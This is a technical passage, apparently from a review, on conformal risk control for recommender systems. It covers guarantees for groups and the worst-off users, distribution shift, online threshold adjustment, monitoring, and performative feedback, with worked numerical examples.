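Gibbs, Cherian and Candès generalised groups to functions that give some users more weight than others. A group is the special case where members have a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0, but weights could also rise gradually with age or time spent on the service. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues explain that the guarantee can fall anywhere between marginal and conditional, depending on the class of functions chosen. They also describe AA-CRC, a method by Blot and colleagues that limits the weighted average of a general loss for every non-negative weighting in the class. The limit holds only up to an extra term that comes from the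 regularisation used to fit the thresholds.

*Conformal@K*, published by Fan, Liu and Pan in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 2026, deals directly with recommenders and, according to its title, offers guarantees for overlapping groups and two-stage systems. Qiao and colleagues report that it limits the risk that the top of a ranking misses what the user wants, and that it also considers a partial loss equal to 1 minus recall. Such a limit can protect a group from lists that omit what its members want, but not from unwanted items.

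Bisht, Gong and Xu propose Conformalized User Group Fairness, which produces sets of items that contain the true item with a chosen probability (the coverage guarantee) and also aims for fairness between user groups. The coverage guarantee is essential because a service can make two groups equal by serving both badly.

### Limits on the worst-off users

A service that doesn't know which groups to protect can instead limit the losses of the worst-off users by capping a chosen percentile of loss. In the video example, suppose each user's loss is the share of videos they flag over a month, and that it equals the risk for their group. The 90th percentile is then 0.5%, the same as a typical user's loss, so capping it would not protect the users with high losses. The 96th percentile is 20%. A percentile limit is therefore useful only if the service chooses a high enough percentile, and it doesn't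 limit the losses of users above that percentile.

An average over the worst-off users avoids this weakness. In the example, the average loss is 20% for the worst-off 5% and 10.25% for the worst-off 10%. *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers a general family of such measures. If K(t) is the loss at quantile t, the spectral risk is the integral of K(t)φ(t) from t = 0 to t = 1, where the weight φ(t) never decreases as t rises and integrates to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 20 on the highest 5% of losses and zero elsewhere gives the average for the worst-off 5%.

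These measures can have distribution-free guarantees because a random sample gives information about the whole distribution of losses. For a setting fixed in advance and n independent users, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now the failure probability), the true share of users above any given loss exceeds the observed share by at most

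√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound holds for all loss levels at once. With 5,000 calibration users and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so if 3% of calibration users flag more than a tenth of their videos, at most about 4.5% of all users do.

The margin matters much more for the worst-off 5%. The unseen 1.5% could all have a loss of 100%, which would make them 30% of that group. If the worst-off 5% of calibration users all have a loss of 20%, the service can guarantee only that the true average loss for the worst-off 5% is below about 44%. With 100,000 calibration users, that limit falls to about 25%. Useful guarantees for the worst-off users therefore need a lot of data, although sharper inequalities would help.

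A service can also use the same margin to limit how much losses vary between users. In the video example, the standard deviation is 4.25 percentage points, nearly three times the average loss, which is a clear warning sign. But the service could meet a limit on variation by making everyone's lists equally bad, so it would also need a limit on the average loss.

All these measures require enough lists from each user. If the service records a single list per person, users with the same underlying risk will have different losses by chance. The worst-off 5% would then include many people who were unlucky once, and the service couldn't tell them apart from people it regularly serves badly.

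### Predicting each user's risk

ReCIRC, the method by Marcondes e Resende and colleagues, adjusts the threshold for each user. It uses a separate training sample to fit a model that predicts a user's expected loss from their features and the threshold. The service then chooses a risk budget, a, and gives each user the least cautious threshold at which their predicted loss is at most a. With the same budget, someone who rarely flags anything might get almost no filtering, while someone with a high predicted loss gets a lot.

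Conformal risk control then uses a calibration set to choose the largest budget that meets the overall limit. The marginal guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, because calibration uses the actual losses.

Protection for individual users depends on the model's predictions. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues prove that a user's expected loss is at most the budget plus the largest amount by which the model underestimates that user's loss at any threshold. If the budget is 1.5% and the model underestimates someone's loss by up to 5 percentage points, their expected loss could be as high as 6.5%. The service can't know the size of this error for each person, so the method doesn't contradict the impossibility result.

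The tests of ReCIRC covered eight settings, none of them a recommender, with an overall limit of 10%. The table gives the average loss in the worst group for four of the real datasets.

| Task | Ordinary conformal risk control | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marking polyps in images | 39.4% | 10.9% |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 18.5% |
| Predicting medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| Labelling texts by topic | 17.2% | 11.4% |

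ReCIRC had the lowest worst-group loss in all eight settings, although some of its leads over AA-CRC were small enough to be due to chance. The results are encouraging, but the groups mostly reflected how hard each case was to predict, which is the kind of variation the model is trained to capture. Groups defined by language or age might improve less if the model lacks the features that explain their losses. On Kuaishou, the rarity of flags would be another obstacle.

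A service can check the predictions by plotting each group's actual average loss against the budget. If a group's loss is above the budget, the model underestimates its risk. The service should plot each group separately because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall plot.

### What counts as one case

A guarantee also depends on whether the service averages over queries, sessions or users. Suppose 10% of users account for 60% of sessions, and the average loss is 0.2% in their sessions and 2% in everyone else's. Over all sessions, the average is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.92%, so a limit of 1% holds. But if the service first averages each person's sessions and then averages over people, which counts everyone equally, the result is 1.82%. A limit on the session average therefore mostly protects heavy users.

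If the concern is how people fare, the user is usually a better unit than the session. Qiao and colleagues assign whole users to calibration or testing, so their limits apply to an average over people. This greatly reduces the effective sample size. A service with 5,000 calibration users and 600 sessions from each has 5,000 cases rather than three million.

Even a limit on each user's share of flagged videos doesn't cap the total harm to that user. At a flagged share of 0.5%, someone who sees 100 lists of 20 videos in a month gets about 10 unwanted videos, while someone who sees 1,000 lists gets about 100. If harm builds up with exposure, the service should define the loss over a whole month instead of a single list.

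Sometimes one recommendation affects several people. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Conformal Inference for Matrix Completion with Applications to Group Recommender Systems*, consider friends choosing a film to watch together. If each of four friends has a rating interval with 90% coverage and the errors are independent, all four intervals are correct only about 66% of the time. Liang and colleagues instead construct intervals that cover everyone's ratings at once with the chosen probability.

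One way to cover all K friends at once is to give each an interval with an error rate of α/K, but this ignores similarities between their errors. Liang and colleagues instead calibrate on artificial groups made from recorded ratings, with weights that correct for differences between recorded and missing ratings. On MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings, their method gave narrower intervals at 90% joint coverage, especially for larger groups. The service can also focus the guarantee on certain films, such as action films, but a narrower focus makes the intervals wider.

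### Letting users choose their own limit

A service could let users choose from a menu of levels and calculate a threshold for each. But the Kuaishou study suggested that a limit on the average over all users may not hold among those who choose a strict level, because they may flag more than other users.

The remaining protection, given by the α/p formula, is weak. If 5% of users choose a limit of 1%, the guarantee only ensures that their average loss is at most 1%/5% = 20%. If 1% or fewer choose it, they have no guarantee.

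ReCIRC could help if the model's features explain the difference. Marcondes e Resende and colleagues prove that if the mix of users changes but people with the same features still respond the same way, the risk exceeds the budget by at most the model's largest underestimate for any type of user. But people who choose a strict setting may be sensitive in ways the other features don't capture. Two people with identical viewing histories might react differently to a violent video, and the more sensitive one is more likely to change the setting.

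A more reliable solution is to calibrate separately on the people who choose each level. The service would need at least 99 calibration users who chose a 1% limit, or 999 who chose 0.1%. Future users of each setting would also have to resemble earlier ones, which they may not if the first people to find it are unusually concerned about what they see. The strictest levels need the most data but will probably attract the fewest people, so a service may be able to guarantee only a few levels.

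## What survives when the data change after calibration

Even a separate threshold for every group relies on next month's users behaving like last month's. If Kuaishou had set a threshold from the month of flags that De Toni and colleagues studied and kept it, the threshold would soon have applied to different users, videos and news. Russo and colleagues, in an abstract in ACM RecSys' *Accepted Contributions*, name drifting preferences and new items as reasons deployed recommenders become stale, and the same changes can invalidate a guarantee.

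These changes come from outside the system. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, distinguish them from changes that a deployed model causes, and note that most real shifts mix the two.

### Who arrives and how they judge

Some changes affect only the inputs, meaning who uses the service and what it offers. In the earlier video example, 5% of users flag 20% of the videos they see, the rest flag 0.5%, and the average just meets a limit of 1.5%. If an advertising campaign raises the smaller group's share to 10%, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%. This exceeds the limit even though no user's opinion of any video has changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same failure for prediction sets, which leave out the right answer too often when more cases come from a harder group.

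Setting separate limits for non-overlapping groups solves the problem of changing group sizes. If each group's average stays at or below 1.5%, so does the average for any mix of the groups. But this doesn't work if a different kind of person joins one of the groups.

Other changes affect how people respond to the same item. After a plane crash, people who used to enjoy videos of aerial stunts may start flagging them. The users and the videos are the same as before, but the old labels are now wrong.

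A service can detect a change in its inputs without labels, because its logs record who arrives and which items are available. It needs new responses to detect a change in how users judge those items. Seasons and news often change both at once, and the service can then detect only part of the change from its logs.

### Why no method can cover every change

A service could collect the same calibration data in two different worlds. In the first, users continue to behave as before. In the second, every user starts flagging every video the day after calibration. The service can't tell from the data which world it is in, so any method will choose the same filter in both.

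In the second world, any list with a video in it has a flagged share of 1, so the risk is the probability that the list is not empty. To keep the risk at or below 5%, the service must return an empty list at least 95% of the time. It must do the same in the first world, where most videos are fine.

A limit on missed items leads to the opposite extreme. Any film in the catalogue could turn out to be the one new users want. A method that meets the limit in every such case must include each film with probability at least 95%, so with 10,000 films the average list would contain at least 9,500.

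Any useful method must therefore either assume something about the change or guarantee less. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. If the shift is unknown and can be arbitrarily large, only a weaker guarantee of average coverage over a stream of data remains.

### How far the limit can slip

One possible assumption is that the new distribution is close to the old one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

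For a fixed threshold, the probability that a list misses the right film can rise by at most this distance, d. The expected value of a partial loss between 0 and 1 can also rise by at most d, because it equals the average, over all levels u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds u, and each of those probabilities can rise by at most d.

The calibrated threshold depends only on the old data. If the new case is independent of those data, its risk under any threshold they produce is at most d higher than before the shift. The old risk averages at most α over calibration sets, so

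risk after the shift ≤ α + d.

With α = 0.05 and a distance of 0.10, the bound becomes 0.15. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies this argument to language models that may decline to answer. Like the original guarantee, the bound holds on average over calibration sets.

The limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, because the shift could change the loss from 0 to 1 in a tenth of cases. The added term doesn't shrink when the original limit is stricter. If a service promises a flagged share of at most 0.1%, a distance of 0.01 raises the limit to 1.1%, which is 11 times as high.

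Some published bounds are looser in this simple setting. Angelopoulos and colleagues add up the distances for all the calibration cases. With 99 cases, each at a distance of 0.10, their bound is 0.05 + 9.9, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) averages the distances instead, and its coverage result gives an error rate of at most about 0.24 in this example. That is higher than 0.15, but the result also applies when each calibration case comes from a different distribution.

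The distance between the old and new raw data can greatly overstate the effect of a change. If a service replaces its entire catalogue, the old and new records have a distance of 1 because no film appears in both, yet users may reject the new films exactly as often as the old ones. The argument above depends only on the distribution of losses, and Barber and colleagues similarly state their main bound in terms of prediction errors. But a service can measure the new losses only by collecting new labels, and once it has enough of them, it may as well recalibrate.

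### Reweighting cases when only the inputs change

If people's judgements stay the same, the old labels are still correct but come in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to correct for this. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises the method, which gives each calibration case with input x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in the new data)/(probability of x in the old data).

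This is called the likelihood ratio. The threshold is the lowest score for which the calibration cases at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, whose score is treated as infinite.

In the video example, the smaller group's share doubles, so its members get a weight of 2. Members of the larger group get 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The weighted average of the old flagged shares is 2.45%, so even before it has any labels from the new mix of users, the service can see that it needs a stricter filter.

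Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, name two conditions for reweighting the calibration data to match new data. The response to a given input must not change, and the service must know the likelihood ratio or estimate it very accurately. Recommenders will often fail the second condition even if they meet the first, because the ratio is hard to estimate across hundreds of user and item features. A video about an event that happened after calibration may have no counterpart in the old data, in which case reweighting that data can't account for it.

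Large weights also make the estimate of the new risk more variable. Suppose 1% of 5,000 calibration users belong to a group that will make up half of all new users. Those 50 people get a weight of 50 each, and everyone else gets about 0.5. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is then only about 200. Aldirawi and colleagues note that capping large weights reduces this variability but usually biases the estimate, and that estimated weights need additional safeguards before a finite-sample guarantee can hold.

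The damage from slightly wrong weights can be gradual. *Show, Don't Ask* (2026) applies the method to an interactive image search, where the loss of coverage depends on twice the total variation distance between the real and assumed models of users' choices. But reweighting can do harm when it isn't needed. Barber and colleagues point out that if the data are exchangeable, reweighting gives up the guarantee that the ordinary method would have provided.

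*GenCAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for making recommendations in changed environments, also assumes that preferences are stable. Its guarantee requires calibration data that are exchangeable with data from the new environment.

### Giving more weight to recent cases

Barber and colleagues' own method doesn't require a likelihood ratio. The service chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, usually based on its age, and gives the new case a weight of 1. It then divides all the weights by their total. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the threshold as the lowest score for which the weights of the calibration cases at or below it add up to at least 1 − α.

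For independent cases, the loss of coverage is at most

2 × (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ),

where vᵢ is the weight of case i after the division and dᵢ is its total variation distance from the new case. Cases that are far from the new one do little damage if they have small weights.

Suppose a service has 1,000 calibration cases, and each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. If each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one, the bound on this loss drops to about 2 points. But this weighting also shrinks the effective sample. The new case now has about 1% of the total weight, as it would with only 99 equally weighted calibration cases, so an error rate below about 1% is possible only by listing the whole catalogue. Giving every calibration case zero weight would remove the loss of coverage, but the service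 would then always list the whole catalogue.

Barber and colleagues tested the idea on electricity use in Australia. Over a long period, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target, while that of the weighted version stayed close to the target. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. They can also help when people's judgements change gradually, because recent labels reflect recent opinions.

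If users' opinions change overnight, every stored label is out of date, so recent labels help no more than old ones. Lee and Zrnic similarly find that retraining on the most recent data works when the shift is mild but not when it is unpredictable.

### Preparing for a range of distributions

A more cautious approach is to calibrate for every distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. Gibbs and Candès describe a method by Cauchois and colleagues that does this. It measures distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation, and replaces α with a stricter error rate so that the original guarantee holds even for the worst distribution within that distance.

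A service can use the earlier total variation bound to keep the risk at or below 0.15 for every distribution within 0.10 of the old one by calibrating at 0.05. This protects against changes in judgement as well as changes in the inputs. But if the limit is 0.05, the service would have to calibrate at −0.05, which leaves only the most cautious setting.

The calibration data contain no information about future shifts, so the range must come from another source. A service might base it on how much its losses changed between past months, but that assumes future changes will be no larger. The guarantee no longer applies if the actual shift falls outside the range, but making the range too wide makes the lists useless.

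Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, apply similar reasoning to choosing items. They consider a range of possible means and covariances for a user's unknown ratings, then select the list with the highest total rating in the worst case. On three public datasets, this gave more diverse lists than existing selection methods at the same accuracy. However, they aim to handle errors in estimated ratings, and the worst-case total does not limit the error rate of future lists.

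### Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives

Gibbs and Candès drop all assumptions about the data and correct the threshold after each outcome. Their method keeps a working error rate αₜ, which it uses in place of α to set the threshold in round t. After each round, it applies the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the list missed the right film and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next list longer, and each success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine successes.

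Over T rounds, the average error differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The proof first shows that the working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the rate falls below 0, the method lists the whole catalogue, so it can't miss and the rate must rise. If the rate goes above 1, the list is empty, so the method must miss and the rate falls. Adding up the updates then shows that the total difference between the errors and their target after t rounds is (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/γ. This total is bounded because the working rate is bounded, so the average difference per round shrinks toward 0 as t grows.

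The table gives the bound for α₁ = 0.1.

| Rounds | Step size 0.005 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.181 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0019 |

With a target of 10%, the average error after 10,000 rounds with the smaller step could be anywhere from about 8.2% to 11.8%. Larger steps give a tighter bound but make the lists vary more in length. Gibbs and Candès chose a step of 0.005 for their experiments because it kept the working rate fairly stable while still letting it adapt.

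In tests on daily stock volatility with a coverage target of 90%, the method performed well for all 12 stocks. A fixed error rate clearly failed for some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The same idea extends to partial losses. Zecchin and Simeone's *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* describes an online method that adjusts a single threshold and limits long-run risk even in the worst case. For a filter on flagged videos, the update would replace errₜ with the share of each list that is flagged.

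### What a long-run average leaves open

The bound applies to the whole sequence and doesn't limit the error on any particular day. A service could meet a 10% target exactly by showing the entire catalogue nine times in every ten and an empty list the tenth time. Those lists contain no information about what anyone wants. The update is meant to do better, but Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make it alternate between lists that are too long and too short.

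Periods of high coverage can also offset periods of low coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) deliberately uses this. After n rounds with coverage θ, another n rounds with coverage 2σ − θ bring the average to the target σ. If the target is 90%, a week at 82% followed by an equally busy week at 98% meets it. For unwanted content, excessive filtering next week would offset distressing videos this week in the average, without helping the people who saw those videos.

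The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful for a single person. With a step of 0.005, the bound falls below 10 percentage points only after 1,810 rounds, or about five years for someone who opens the app once a day. A service would have to pool its users into one stream to get a useful bound sooner, and the guarantee would then apply to an average over users as well as over time.

The updates depend on prompt feedback, which a recommender may never get, especially about films it left off the list. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes a correction for missing feedback that divides each step by the probability of receiving feedback. If a tenth of lists get feedback, each update moves the threshold ten times as far. This keeps the expected long-run average on target if the service knows the probabilities. But if people upset by a list tend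 to close the app without flagging anything, the feedback will make the lists look better than they were.

When outcomes arrive late, *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package for time series, updates each threshold with the latest outcome available, even if it belongs to a much earlier forecast. The long-run guarantee can still hold under certain conditions. But if a service measures satisfaction 30 days after a recommendation, its threshold will not reflect a sudden change for at least 30 days. Adjustment can take time even with immediate feedback, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most existing methods adapt slowly.

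### Few tests on recommendation data

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on stocks, electricity and other time series, and rarely directly on recommendations. Experiments on recommenders usually don't test what happens when the data change. De Toni and colleagues, for example, drew their calibration and test data from the same days. The month of data they used is public, so researchers could calibrate on the first three weeks and test on the last to see how long a fixed threshold remains valid.

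*CARE*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, directly addresses changes during use. It works with any recommender and produces lists of varying length. One part monitors the losses, locates changes in users' behaviour and recalibrates the threshold when it finds one. Another combines several ways of building the list and gives more weight to those that keep it short. The method has finite-sample guarantees for risk over a stream of interactions and, according to its abstract, made recommendations more robust on multiple datasets and models. It responds to uncertainty by showing more items, which suits a limit on missed items, but a limit on unwanted content would usually require showing fewer.

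*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026) adjusts a threshold during sessions in which each recommendation can affect what the user wants next. A model estimates each item's long-term value, and the threshold determines which items can be recommended. Since nobody knows the true long-term values, the method uses a proxy target, a set of items that stand in for the best choices. A miss occurs when none of these items passes the threshold.

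The update has the same form as Gibbs and Candès's. With a constant step η, the average miss rate over T rounds differs from its target by at most (W + η)/(ηT), where W is the range of values that the threshold must cover. This holds even if the model and the users change. But with W = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound for a session of 20 recommendations is 0.55, which is too loose to offer much protection. If the service also caps the number of items, the cap can cause further misses that the update doesn't control.

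Si and Wei compared two versions of their method with four others in 19 simulated settings based on KuaiRand and MovieLens. In every setting, at least one version had the highest catalogue diversity, between 1.11 and 5.21 times that of the best competing method, with sessions of competitive length. These results are encouraging for variety, but tests on simulated users can't show how well the method would work if real users' tastes changed, and the guarantee covers only the proxy target. Si and Wei also prove that even when the system keeps a valuable item, it may still choose a worse one from those that remain.

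### Detecting that a guarantee has lapsed

A service that can't prevent a guarantee from failing can still try to detect the failure. Barber and colleagues mention conformal tests that detect any departure from exchangeability, but many departures are harmless. A sudden fashion for cookery videos would trigger such a test even if users were as happy as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed monitoring the risk instead, so that the service gets a warning only when the change makes its errors meaningfully worse. With their method, the service can check continuously without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

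A simple test of this type works like a series of bets against the guarantee. The service starts with a total of 1 and, after each labelled case, multiplies it by 1 + b(L − α), where L is the loss and b is a fixed number between 0 and 1/α. If the expected loss of each new case, given the earlier ones, is at most α, the expected multiplier is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, however long the service continues the test and however often it checks the total.

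With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off when the total reaches 20. Suppose each list either fails completely or has no loss. If the risk has risen to 0.15, the total typically takes about 43 labelled cases to reach 20 with b = 2.1. If the risk has risen only to 0.06, it takes about 3,000 even with the best choice of b.

A monitor that has run for a long time may take much longer to detect a change. If the first 1,000 cases have a risk of exactly 0.05, the total shrinks so far that the same rise to 0.15 takes more than 700 cases to detect. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a monitor with a single starting point misses shifts that go back and forth, and addresses it by comparing many starting points and using the largest deviation. A service could likewise start a new series of bets every day, but it would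 have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the series.

Frequent monitoring of a working recommender is practical. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that has checked three product recommendation placements every four hours for over six months. It once traced a fault to a particular product category and component, which allowed a fix within the same monitoring cycle. A judge assesses the recommendations, and the system regularly re-scores a fixed set of examples to detect changes in the judge. Using a judge is faster than waiting for user feedback, but the system could miss a change in users' opinions if the judge's standards stay the same.

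An alarm always comes after some users have seen bad lists, and it doesn't supply a new threshold. To recalibrate, the service needs enough labels from after the change. Until it has them, it can switch to its most cautious setting. For a filter on unwanted videos, that may be an empty list. Users can't flag anything in an empty list, so the service would have to show some of them less filtered lists to learn what it can safely show everyone else.

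## What survives when recommendations change the users

The recommender itself causes some changes in the data. A new threshold changes what people see, which can change what they like, click and report, and which of them stay. The calibration data came from people responding to the old threshold, and they may behave differently under the new one.

Researchers call this effect performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app. If the app predicts that a side road will be fastest, so many drivers may take it that it becomes congested and the prediction turns out wrong.

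The standard model uses a distribution map, D, where D(θ) is the distribution of the data a service would collect after deploying system θ. An ordinary guarantee uses calibration data from D(old system) but is meant to hold for data from D(new system).

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms that shows how a small intervention can have lasting effects. In a campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

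The analysis compared 100,000 treatment users with 100,000 control users. About 18% of the treatment group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign, and engagement remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users wanted celebrity content. The reminders gave it new data about this demand, and it then showed them more of that content. Because the platform assigned users at random, the evidence that the campaign raised usage is strong. The explanation is less certain because it rests on patterns in what the platform showed different users. The study did not measure flags, but a threshold calibrated before the campaign would have been applied to different feeds after it.

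### How strongly the data respond

No guarantee can cover every possible user reaction, so the methods below assume a limit, called the sensitivity, on how strongly the data respond to changes in the system. Similar systems must produce similar data, and the difference between their data can be at most the sensitivity times the difference between the systems.

Lee and Zrnic combine this with outside change by treating the data as a mixture. A share a comes from a distribution that the system doesn't affect, and the rest comes from D(θ). If a is one half, the feedback through retraining is half as strong as it would be if the system affected all the data.

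### Loosening a filter in small steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for relaxing a service's threshold gradually while keeping the risk within its limit at every step. As before, a larger λ is more cautious. The method requires a loss that never rises as λ increases and a safe setting at which the loss is always zero. For a filter on flagged videos, the safe setting could be one that returns an empty list.

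1. Deploy the safe setting.
2. Collect fresh labelled data from users who are responding to the current setting.
3. Find the smallest λ that satisfies the following condition, where c is a margin for sampling error and τ is an allowance for users' reactions:

   mean loss at λ on the fresh data + c + τ × (current setting − λ) ≤ α.

4. Deploy that λ if it is below the current setting. Repeat from step 2 until a round lowers the threshold by no more than a minimum amount fixed in advance.

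Suppose α is 0.10, c is 0.02, τ is 0.5 and the safe setting is λ = 1. Even if the measured loss is zero at every setting, the first move can be at most (0.10 − 0.02)/0.5 = 0.16, so λ can fall no lower than 0.84. If the next sample shows a loss of 0.04 at every setting the service might choose, the second move can be at most 0.08.

The proof splits the risk after a move into two parts. The first is the new threshold's risk among users still accustomed to the old one, which with high probability is at most the measured loss plus c. The second is the change in risk as users react. If the sensitivity is γ, this change is at most γ times the size of the move, so the allowance covers it whenever τ is at least γ. The allowances don't add up over time because each new sample already reflects users' reactions to earlier moves.

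With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α at every setting the service deploys. The final risk is also no more than a chosen amount below α, so the method doesn't stop far too early. This needs a lot of data. In the example, with δ = 0.1 and λ between 0 and 1, the service must plan for up to 100 rounds to end with a risk between 0.05 and 0.10. With Hoeffding's inequality, it then needs about 9,500 fresh cases per round to get a margin of 0.02. Li and colleagues use sharper bounds in practice.

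The service usually doesn't know γ, which is the weak point of this method. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a large enough τ. If τ is 0.5 but γ is 1, the first move of 0.16 could produce a risk of 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, nearly twice the limit.

A limit on the losses of the worst-off users needs an even larger allowance. For the average loss over the worst-off 10%, τ must be at least 10γ, because the entire reaction might occur among those users.

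### From credit applications to recommendations

Li and colleagues tested the method on credit data. A model predicted each applicant's chance of serious delinquency, and the system approved applicants below a cutoff. The loss counted approved applicants who became delinquent. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough for approval. With a risk limit of 0.3 and 2,000 cases per round, the method stayed within the limit when τ was large enough for the theorem to apply. It also did so for some smaller values of τ, since actual reactions can be milder than the worst case.

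In that test, γ was at most 1.38. The experimenters could check this because they had written the rule for how applicants reacted, but a video service has no such rule for its users.

The credit data also contained the outcome for every applicant, but a video service has no flags for videos that its current filter hides, so it can't compute the loss at looser settings, which step 3 requires. The service could collect those flags by showing looser lists to a small random group, but these users would then be reacting to a different setting from everyone else.

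The service must also wait for users to finish reacting before it collects each sample, because the basic model of performativity assumes that the data depend only on the system now in use. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) suggests that the wait could be long. In a month-long field test on a platform for short-term jobs, a new algorithm clearly shifted recommendations towards active listings but did not detectably increase how many of those jobs were filled. In a simulation, the number of workers subscribed to these listings was still changing after 200 rounds, although rounds are hard to translate into days.

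### Coverage after the system settles

A service that keeps retraining its model may eventually reach a performatively stable model, meaning that retraining on the data that results from using it gives the same model again. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when a prediction set can have guaranteed coverage at this equilibrium.

They measure sensitivity by L, the largest ratio of the total variation distance between two data distributions to the distance between the models that produced them. Suppose L is below 1 and the service has a model within a distance e of the stable one. It fixes the model, deploys it, and then runs split conformal prediction on fresh data. Coverage at equilibrium is at least

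1 − α − L × e.

If the target is 90%, L = 0.5 and e = 0.04, coverage is at least 88%. The proof combines the ordinary conformal guarantee for the current model's data with the earlier total variation bound for the shift to equilibrium.

The ordinary guarantee holds for any value of L. A service that fixes its model, lets users adjust, and then calibrates on fresh data gets ordinary coverage as long as the model and people's reactions to it stay the same. The service needs the rest of the theorem only to make a promise about an equilibrium it hasn't reached.

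Mahrous and Di Pietro's theorem assumes that users react to the model but not to the threshold that calibration sets. This matters for recommenders because the threshold determines which items people see, so calibrating it can change the data again. Performative Risk Control allows for this, but it requires the service to change the threshold in small steps.

### Why strong feedback can rule out a guarantee

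Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L can be 1 or more, no method that gives useful answers can guarantee coverage at equilibrium in every environment. The proof uses two environments that look almost identical until the system reaches equilibrium.

Suppose a service predicts the probability that users will like a film. In one possible world, the true probability is 0.0001 above whatever the service predicts, up to a maximum of 0.9999. In another, it is 0.0001 below, down to a minimum of 0.0001. If the service predicts 50%, the true figure is 50.01% in the first world and 49.99% in the second. The service can't tell which world it is in from 1,000 labelled cases, even if it tries other predictions.

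Each retraining raises the prediction slightly in the first world and lowers it slightly in the second. At equilibrium, almost everyone likes the film in the first world and almost nobody does in the second. The only useful prediction sets are "like" and "not like", and each has almost no coverage in the wrong world. The service can be sure of coverage in both worlds only by answering "either". For any sample size, the proof uses two worlds whose difference is too small to detect from the sample.

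This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every system with L above 1 will fail. In the example, even perfect retraining would take about 5,000 rounds to get from 50% to either equilibrium. The service could recalibrate after each round and protect its current users throughout.

The value of L also depends on the units. If the service wrote its predictions as percentages instead of probabilities from 0 to 1, the distance between any two models would be 100 times as large, and L would be one hundredth as large for the same users. The boundary at 1 makes sense in the proof because the prediction and the true probability are on the same scale, but a recommender with millions of parameters has no obvious shared scale of this kind.

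### The cost in data

When L is below 1, useful guarantees are possible but may need much more data, because feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose the probability of liking a film is 0.05 + 0.9θ, where θ is the predicted probability, so L is 0.9. The prediction settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.50. If the first term is 0.06 instead of 0.05, it settles at 0.60. Raising the probability of liking the film by one percentage point at every fixed prediction therefore raises the equilibrium by ten points.

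In general, feedback magnifies the difference by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Since reducing a statistical error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data, the required sample grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)².

| L | Data required, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

These figures come from a worst-case lower bound and ignore logarithmic factors. Mahrous and Di Pietro have a method that roughly matches this lower bound if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. The bound for their more general method grows with 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 at L = 0.9.

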